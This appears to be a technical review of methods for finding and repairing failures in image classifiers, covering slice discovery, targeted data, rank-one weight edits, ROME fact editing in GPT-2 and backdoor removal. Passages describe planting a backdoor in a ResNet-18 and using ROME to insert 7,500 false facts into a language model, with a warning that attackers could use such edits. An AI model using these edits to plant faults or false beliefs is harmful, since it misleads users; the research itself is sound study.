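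Chest X-rays were a test with no planted failure. The classifier had to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among patients without it, 38% of the images were "AP" images, taken with the beam passing from front to back. Hospitals often take these when a patient is too ill to stand. AP images made up 55% of the classifier's errors in this group and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. By these figures, the classifier was wrong on about 18% of AP images and 9% of the others, so it did fail more often on AP images. It is less certain that the classifier relied on the AP view itself, because these images are often less clear and the patients tend to be sicker. The SVM flagged more than twice as many images as the classifier got wrong, so it is better at suggesting a pattern than at picking out individual errors.

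### How often are the patterns right?

The method finds only one direction per class. If a classifier fails on both black dogs and dogs in snow, the SVM's direction will either match one failure better or fall between the two. The captions come from a prewritten list, so a failure on blurred photographs will get some other description if no caption mentions blur. The SVM also can't find a pattern that CLIP doesn't encode, which probably excludes many of the imperceptible patterns behind adversarial examples and perhaps some visible ones.

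Failure directions are one of several slice discovery methods, which look for groups ("slices") of similar examples on which a model does badly. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, compared three such methods on a vision transformer that had to recognise the people in CelebA photographs as people. It was right 94% of the time but often labelled people in hats as artifacts. CelebA comes with labels for attributes such as hats and beards, so the researchers could identify the five combinations with the highest error rates. Women in hats had the highest, at 69%. The researchers then measured the overlap between each method's top group and these five combinations, dividing the number of photographs in both by the number in either.

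| Method | Photographs in top group | Error rate in group | Overlap with the five worst combinations | Share of all missed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure directions | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11–0.16 | 24% |
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13–0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31–0.32 | 33% |

Domino looks for several clusters in CLIP's space, and Spotlight uses the tested model's own features. Failure directions had the lowest overlap, although this measure also gives a low score to a small group that covers only part of a much larger one. Failure directions also produced the most useful caption, which correctly mentioned hats but missed the second half of each combination, such as being a woman. Domino's descriptions were too general to help, and Spotlight provides none. The comparison favours methods that find weaknesses CelebA's labels can describe. This suits the researchers' own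 method, which searches through combinations of such labels. That method uses CLIP to assign the labels, and the researchers had to correct for CLIP's mistakes on some visible traits, such as pale skin.

A developer also has to draw the right conclusion from a group of photographs. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and had them describe where an object-recognition model failed. The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. The students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time for groups of randomly chosen errors, 49% for groups from a method called PlaneSpot, and 73% for groups from Domino. Only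 Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

The study didn't include failure directions, but one of its findings is a concern for anyone who uses them. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods look for errors. Twenty photographs in which the model misses broccoli on pizza may look like a clear pattern even if it recognises the broccoli in most other such photographs. Three students looked at each group that Domino or PlaneSpot produced, and they all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. The remedy is to test a description on new photographs before acting on it. Jain and colleagues did something close to this by measuring accuracy on the test photographs nearest to each caption. Accuracy was lower for the "hard" captions than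 for the "easy" ones, but they used CLIP to choose the photographs, so the check wasn't independent of the method.

### Repair with targeted data

A diffusion model can generate training data from a failure's caption. The lab tried this on CIFAR-10 with a classifier it had trained on only a fifth of the data, because a fully trained one made too few errors to study. The SVM's captions identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard. The lab generated 100 pictures per class from the hard captions, added them to the training data and retrained the last layer. This improved accuracy on real photographs close to those captions more than adding generic generated pictures did. But overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%, compared with 78.4% for the generic pictures. One possible reason is that generated pictures differ from the dataset in unintended ways, as they did with the plates.

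Real photographs worked without this loss. On CIFAR-100, the lab used the SVM to choose 100 extra photographs per class from a pool it had set aside. These helped the depleted types more than randomly chosen photographs did, and they raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% for the random ones. This method requires a pool of unused, labelled photographs that includes the hard cases.

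One repair that needs no extra data is to give hard examples more weight in training. When the lab doubled the weight of the faces that the SVM flagged in CelebA, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.8% on old women and from 56.8% to 59.0% on young men. Doubling the weight of the true hard groups, using CelebA's own labels, did hardly any better, at 56.9% and 60.0%. The SVM had therefore identified the hard groups well enough, but even with the true labels, the classifier still misclassified more than 40% of old women.

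## Can a classifier be repaired by rewriting its weights?

Adding pictures, whether real or generated, or reweighting existing ones changes a classifier only indirectly, through more training. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that even a carefully chosen dataset can leave a model with unintended rules. Their method edits the model directly, changing the weights of a single layer so that the classifier treats, for example, a snowy road as if it were an ordinary one.

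### A layer as a memory

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed the underlying technique in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, for networks that produce pictures. They treated a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that maps each input vector k, the key, to an output vector v = Wk, the value. In a convolutional layer, each key describes one small region of the image, and similar regions in different images have similar keys. Changing the value for the "dome" key should therefore change the domes in every picture.

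The hard part is to change one value and disturb the others as little as possible. Suppose the layer already stores keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, … as accurately as a matrix can, so that W minimises the total squared error Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖². If the matrix K has the keys as its columns and V has the values, this means that

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should still minimise the error, but now under the condition that a chosen key k\* gives a new value v\*. The condition adds one term to the equation:

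W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. A concept usually covers several regions of an image and so has several keys. Santurkar and colleagues therefore write the update as

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction that the concept's keys share (their top eigenvector). With only one key, d points the same way as k\*. C measures how large the layer's other keys are along each direction, and the vector Λ sets how far each output moves. The edit is rank-one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of C⁻¹d.

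A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how it works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every input unchanged. Say that (1, 0) stands for snow and (0, 1) for road, and that snow should now give the value for road. Then d = (1, 0), and Λ is the new value minus the old one, (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), with these results:

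| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), snow | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), road | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), both | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edit works for snow and doesn't affect road, but it also changes the output for the mixed input to (0, 2). In general, the output for an input x changes by Λ times the overlap between x and C⁻¹d, so an edit also affects any concept that overlaps with the edited one.

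C reduces the edit's effect on common inputs. Suppose the key is (1, 1) and the second direction is much more common in the data, so C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal. If we ignored C, the edit would move the output for (0, 1) half as far as the output for the key. With C, it moves that output only a tenth as far. The output for the rarer input (1, 0) moves nine-tenths as far, so the edit mostly affects rare inputs.

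Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so no formula gives Λ exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹d and search for the Λ that brings the layer's output closest to the new value. When they replaced domes with spires in a network that generates churches, the edit changed 92% of the dome pixels and disturbed the rest of the picture much less than fine-tuning all the weights, which changed only 41% of the dome pixels.

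### Snowy roads and the word "iPod"

Editing a classifier requires an exemplar, a pair of images that differ only in the concept to be changed. Santurkar and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. The keys are the edited layer's inputs for the snowy version, and the values are its outputs for the original. The edit makes the layer respond to the snowy road as it did to the ordinary one. It doesn't use the label "police van", so there is no obvious reason for it to work only on police vans.

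They applied this edit to a VGG16 and tested it on real photographs of seven other classes, such as fire trucks and school buses, in snow. The edit reduced errors in several classes, whereas fine-tuning on the same exemplar didn't help. The test used only about 20 photographs per class, and just nine of traffic lights.

The edit could harm classes for which snow is a useful clue, such as "ski". On the 246 ImageNet test photographs that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct classifications. The overall drop is small, but 246 photographs are too few to rule out serious harm to a particular class.

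The second test used CLIP, which other researchers had fooled by attaching a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to household objects. Santurkar and colleagues repeated this with six objects, including a mug and a wine bottle. CLIP labelled them as iPods, but recognised them when the paper was blank. An edit that mapped the word to a blank area fixed all of these errors, whether the exemplar was a photograph of a labelled teapot or a picture of a can opener with typed text pasted onto it.

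Fine-tuning the edited layer and all later layers also fixed most of the errors, but CLIP then associated the word "iPod" with teapots and got worse at recognising real iPods. This is probably because the training example was labelled "teapot", whereas the edit uses no labels. The experiment used only one word, so it isn't clear whether the same edit would help against a piece of paper that reads "piano".

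### A larger test with repainted photographs

For a larger test, they altered photographs automatically. A segmentation model, which labels the pixels of an image by what they show, located concepts such as roads, wheels and grass. A style-transfer model then repainted them to look, for example, snowy, wooden or covered in graffiti. They kept only concepts whose repainting lowered accuracy by at least 15% in three or more classes. They also excluded cases in which the concept was essential to the class, because a classifier can't be expected, for example, to tell a poodle from a terrier after the dog has been repainted.

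All exemplars for an edit came from one class, such as cars with wooden wheels, and the test also included other classes, such as scooters with wooden wheels. The measure of success was

errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

The score counts only photographs that the classifier got right before the repainting. If repainting causes 40 errors, an edit that reduces them to 30 scores 25%, and an edit that raises them to 50 scores −25%.

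With three exemplars, edits often reduced errors in the other classes by more than 20 percentage points on this measure. The improvement carried over to wooden textures that differed from those in the exemplars. Fine-tuning helped the class that supplied the exemplars but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. Fine-tuning may be a weak baseline, since three pictures with the same label are a poor training set. A closer comparison is a version of the edit with the same keys and values but no rank-one restriction. It did significantly worse, so the restriction seems to prevent the layer from overfitting to a few exemplars.

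The repainted photographs also help find faults. If accuracy on a class drops when the grass is repainted, the classifier probably relies on grass for that class. Repainting grass lowered a VGG16's accuracy on "croquet ball" by 25% but had no effect on "collie". The class "groom" depended on dresses, and "tench", a fish, depended on people, probably because anglers hold it up for the camera. Repainting trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30%, but a VGG16's by less than 5%.

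This approach tests many classes without 3D models or newly generated scenes, but the drop in accuracy depends partly on the new style. Graffiti, for example, lowered accuracy more than wood did, so comparisons between concepts are safest when they use the same set of styles.

### How much data does an edit need?

Santurkar and colleagues describe their approach as needing "virtually no additional data collection". In the synthetic test, the edit itself needed only a few exemplars, but choosing its settings took more data. For each combination of concept and style, they tried several layers and learning rates and chose the best using validation images, which a developer with only three exemplars wouldn't have. These images made up 30% of the repainted photographs outside the exemplars and included other classes.

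The snow and "iPod" tests are better evidence for the claim because the researchers used settings that had worked well in the synthetic test, without tuning them on the new photographs. But even these edits need C, which the researchers computed from the entire ordinary test set. These images don't need labels, and a developer probably has some already, so the method reduces the need for new data more than the total amount of data required.

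Rewriting the weights also requires a developer who already knows what is wrong. The developer has to suspect that snow is causing errors, make a picture that isolates it, and decide that the classifier should ignore it in every class. Santurkar and colleagues say this takes domain expertise, and that the snow edit might be a mistake if some classes can't be recognised without snow. They also warn that attackers could use the same technique to introduce faults, such as changing how a model treats a particular demographic group.

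### Editing facts in a language model

David Bau, who worked on both the generator and the classifier papers, then helped apply the same update to language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They added noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points.

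Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a matrix in one of these middle layers. The key is the vector that represents "Space Needle" there, averaged over several contexts. The researchers find the value by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Because this matrix has no nonlinear step after it within its block, a formula gives Λ directly:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

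"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts, one at a time, and checking whether the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. It did so in 100% of cases with the original wording and in 96.4% with paraphrases. For related subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Fine-tuning one layer did worse on both paraphrases (87.9%) and related subjects (40.4%).

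An edit can make one answer more probable without giving the model a consistent new belief. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, a claim that wasn't part of the edit. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update those facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the approach to many facts at once by calculating a joint update and spreading it over several layers.

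### Choosing which parts to change

Madry's lab later developed COAR, a method that starts from the parts of a network instead of a pair of images. COAR, introduced in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024), estimates how much each part contributes to a prediction. It works much like LIME, but switches off filters inside the network instead of regions of the image. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, the researchers set a random 5% to zero, recorded the right class's score minus the highest wrong class's score, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then used linear regression to give each filter a weight for each image.

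These weights predicted the effect of new random combinations better than four other methods did. Shah and colleagues then used them to choose which filters to zero in order to correct individual errors, make a classifier forget a class, improve accuracy on subpopulations where it did poorly, find planted faults, or reduce errors caused by misleading text like the "iPod" label.

The COAR paper acknowledges a problem similar to missingness bias. Setting a filter to zero gives the rest of the network unusual inputs, so the result doesn't show what the network would do if the filter had never existed. This matters less for repair than for explanation, because the repair also consists of setting filters to zero.

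In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) used a similar linear estimate to find the training examples that most harmed accuracy on the worst-performing groups. Removing those examples and retraining raised the worst group's accuracy on a CelebA age task from 56.7% to 75.6%.

### Known corruptions and new environments

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that rank-one edits suit known corruptions better than new environments. One such corruption is a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the network assigns a chosen label to any picture containing it. The network has trained on both clean and corrupted pictures, so it already computes the right value, and the edit only has to connect the corrupted key to it. In a new environment,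 a few pictures may give a poor estimate of the key, and the key may point in a direction that C doesn't cover.

The concern about too few pictures is reasonable. The concern about C is less convincing, at least for a linear layer, because an edit in a direction orthogonal to every stored key doesn't change any stored value. Their experiments also don't compare known corruptions with new environments, and the snow test is some evidence that edits can help in new environments.

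On known corruptions, their results are strong. They planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 by adding a logo to 0.1% of its ImageNet training pictures and labelling these as tench. They then compared edits with fine-tuning of the last convolutional layer:

| Repair | Clean pictures used | Overall accuracy | Pictures with the logo labelled "tench" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 68.42% | 21.86% |
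| Edit to the last layer | 1 | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Edits to selected layers | 1 | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Edits to selected layers | 20 | 68.84% | 0.12% |

The paper's main addition is a method for selecting which layers to edit. Yang and colleagues found that the best layer to edit varies with the network and the fault, so they estimate how much an edit to each layer would help, edit the most promising one and repeat. When they checked the estimates by editing every layer, the estimates had correctly identified the best one for four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNets. With a single clean picture, selecting layers weakened the backdoor further but lowered overall accuracy by about one more point.

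They say that earlier methods, including the 2021 one, edit the last convolutional layer by default, which is only partly right. Santurkar and colleagues edited the last layer in the snow and "iPod" tests, but they chose it because it had done well in the synthetic test, where they selected the layer separately for each combination of concept and style. They also found that edits to later layers generally worked better. Both findings can be true, since a logo and a snowy road are different kinds of pattern and a network may process them in different layers.

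A test on skin lesions is more realistic because the fault was already in the data. Many photographs of benign lesions contain coloured patches, and a classifier was 87.5% accurate on benign lesions with patches but 61.5% accurate on those without. Yang and colleagues painted skin over the patches in ten photographs and used these for the edit. The edit stopped the classifier from relying on the patches and reduced the gap from 26 points to 1.5, mostly because accuracy on photographs with patches fell to 62.5%. It didn't make the classifier better at recognising benign lesions without patches.

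An even smaller edit changes one weight per class in the decision layer. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*. It raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, from 75.3% to 93.2%. But to find which weights to change, they trained a copy of the decision layer on 16,788 pictures to recognise backgrounds. They also chose the strength of the edit by checking which group did worst, which requires knowing which group each picture belongs to.

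Results like these are hard to compare across papers. Group DRO, a standard training method that focuses on the worst group, scores 91.4% on Waterbirds in Hakemi and colleagues' comparison, 72.5% in the lab's paper on removing training examples and 63.6% in Yang and colleagues' paper. These differences between set-ups are larger than many of the improvements the papers report.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a repair that is more like switching off one deep feature in a sparse layer than rewriting weights. The researchers separated a vision transformer's internal activity into simpler features, then switched off spurious ones, such as graffiti for the class "freight car". They identified each spurious feature from a single picture. Across seven ImageNet classes, the chance that a picture of the real object outscored one with only the spurious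 feature rose from 85.4% to 90.4%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. A method that analysed all of each class's training pictures raised that chance to 91.7%.
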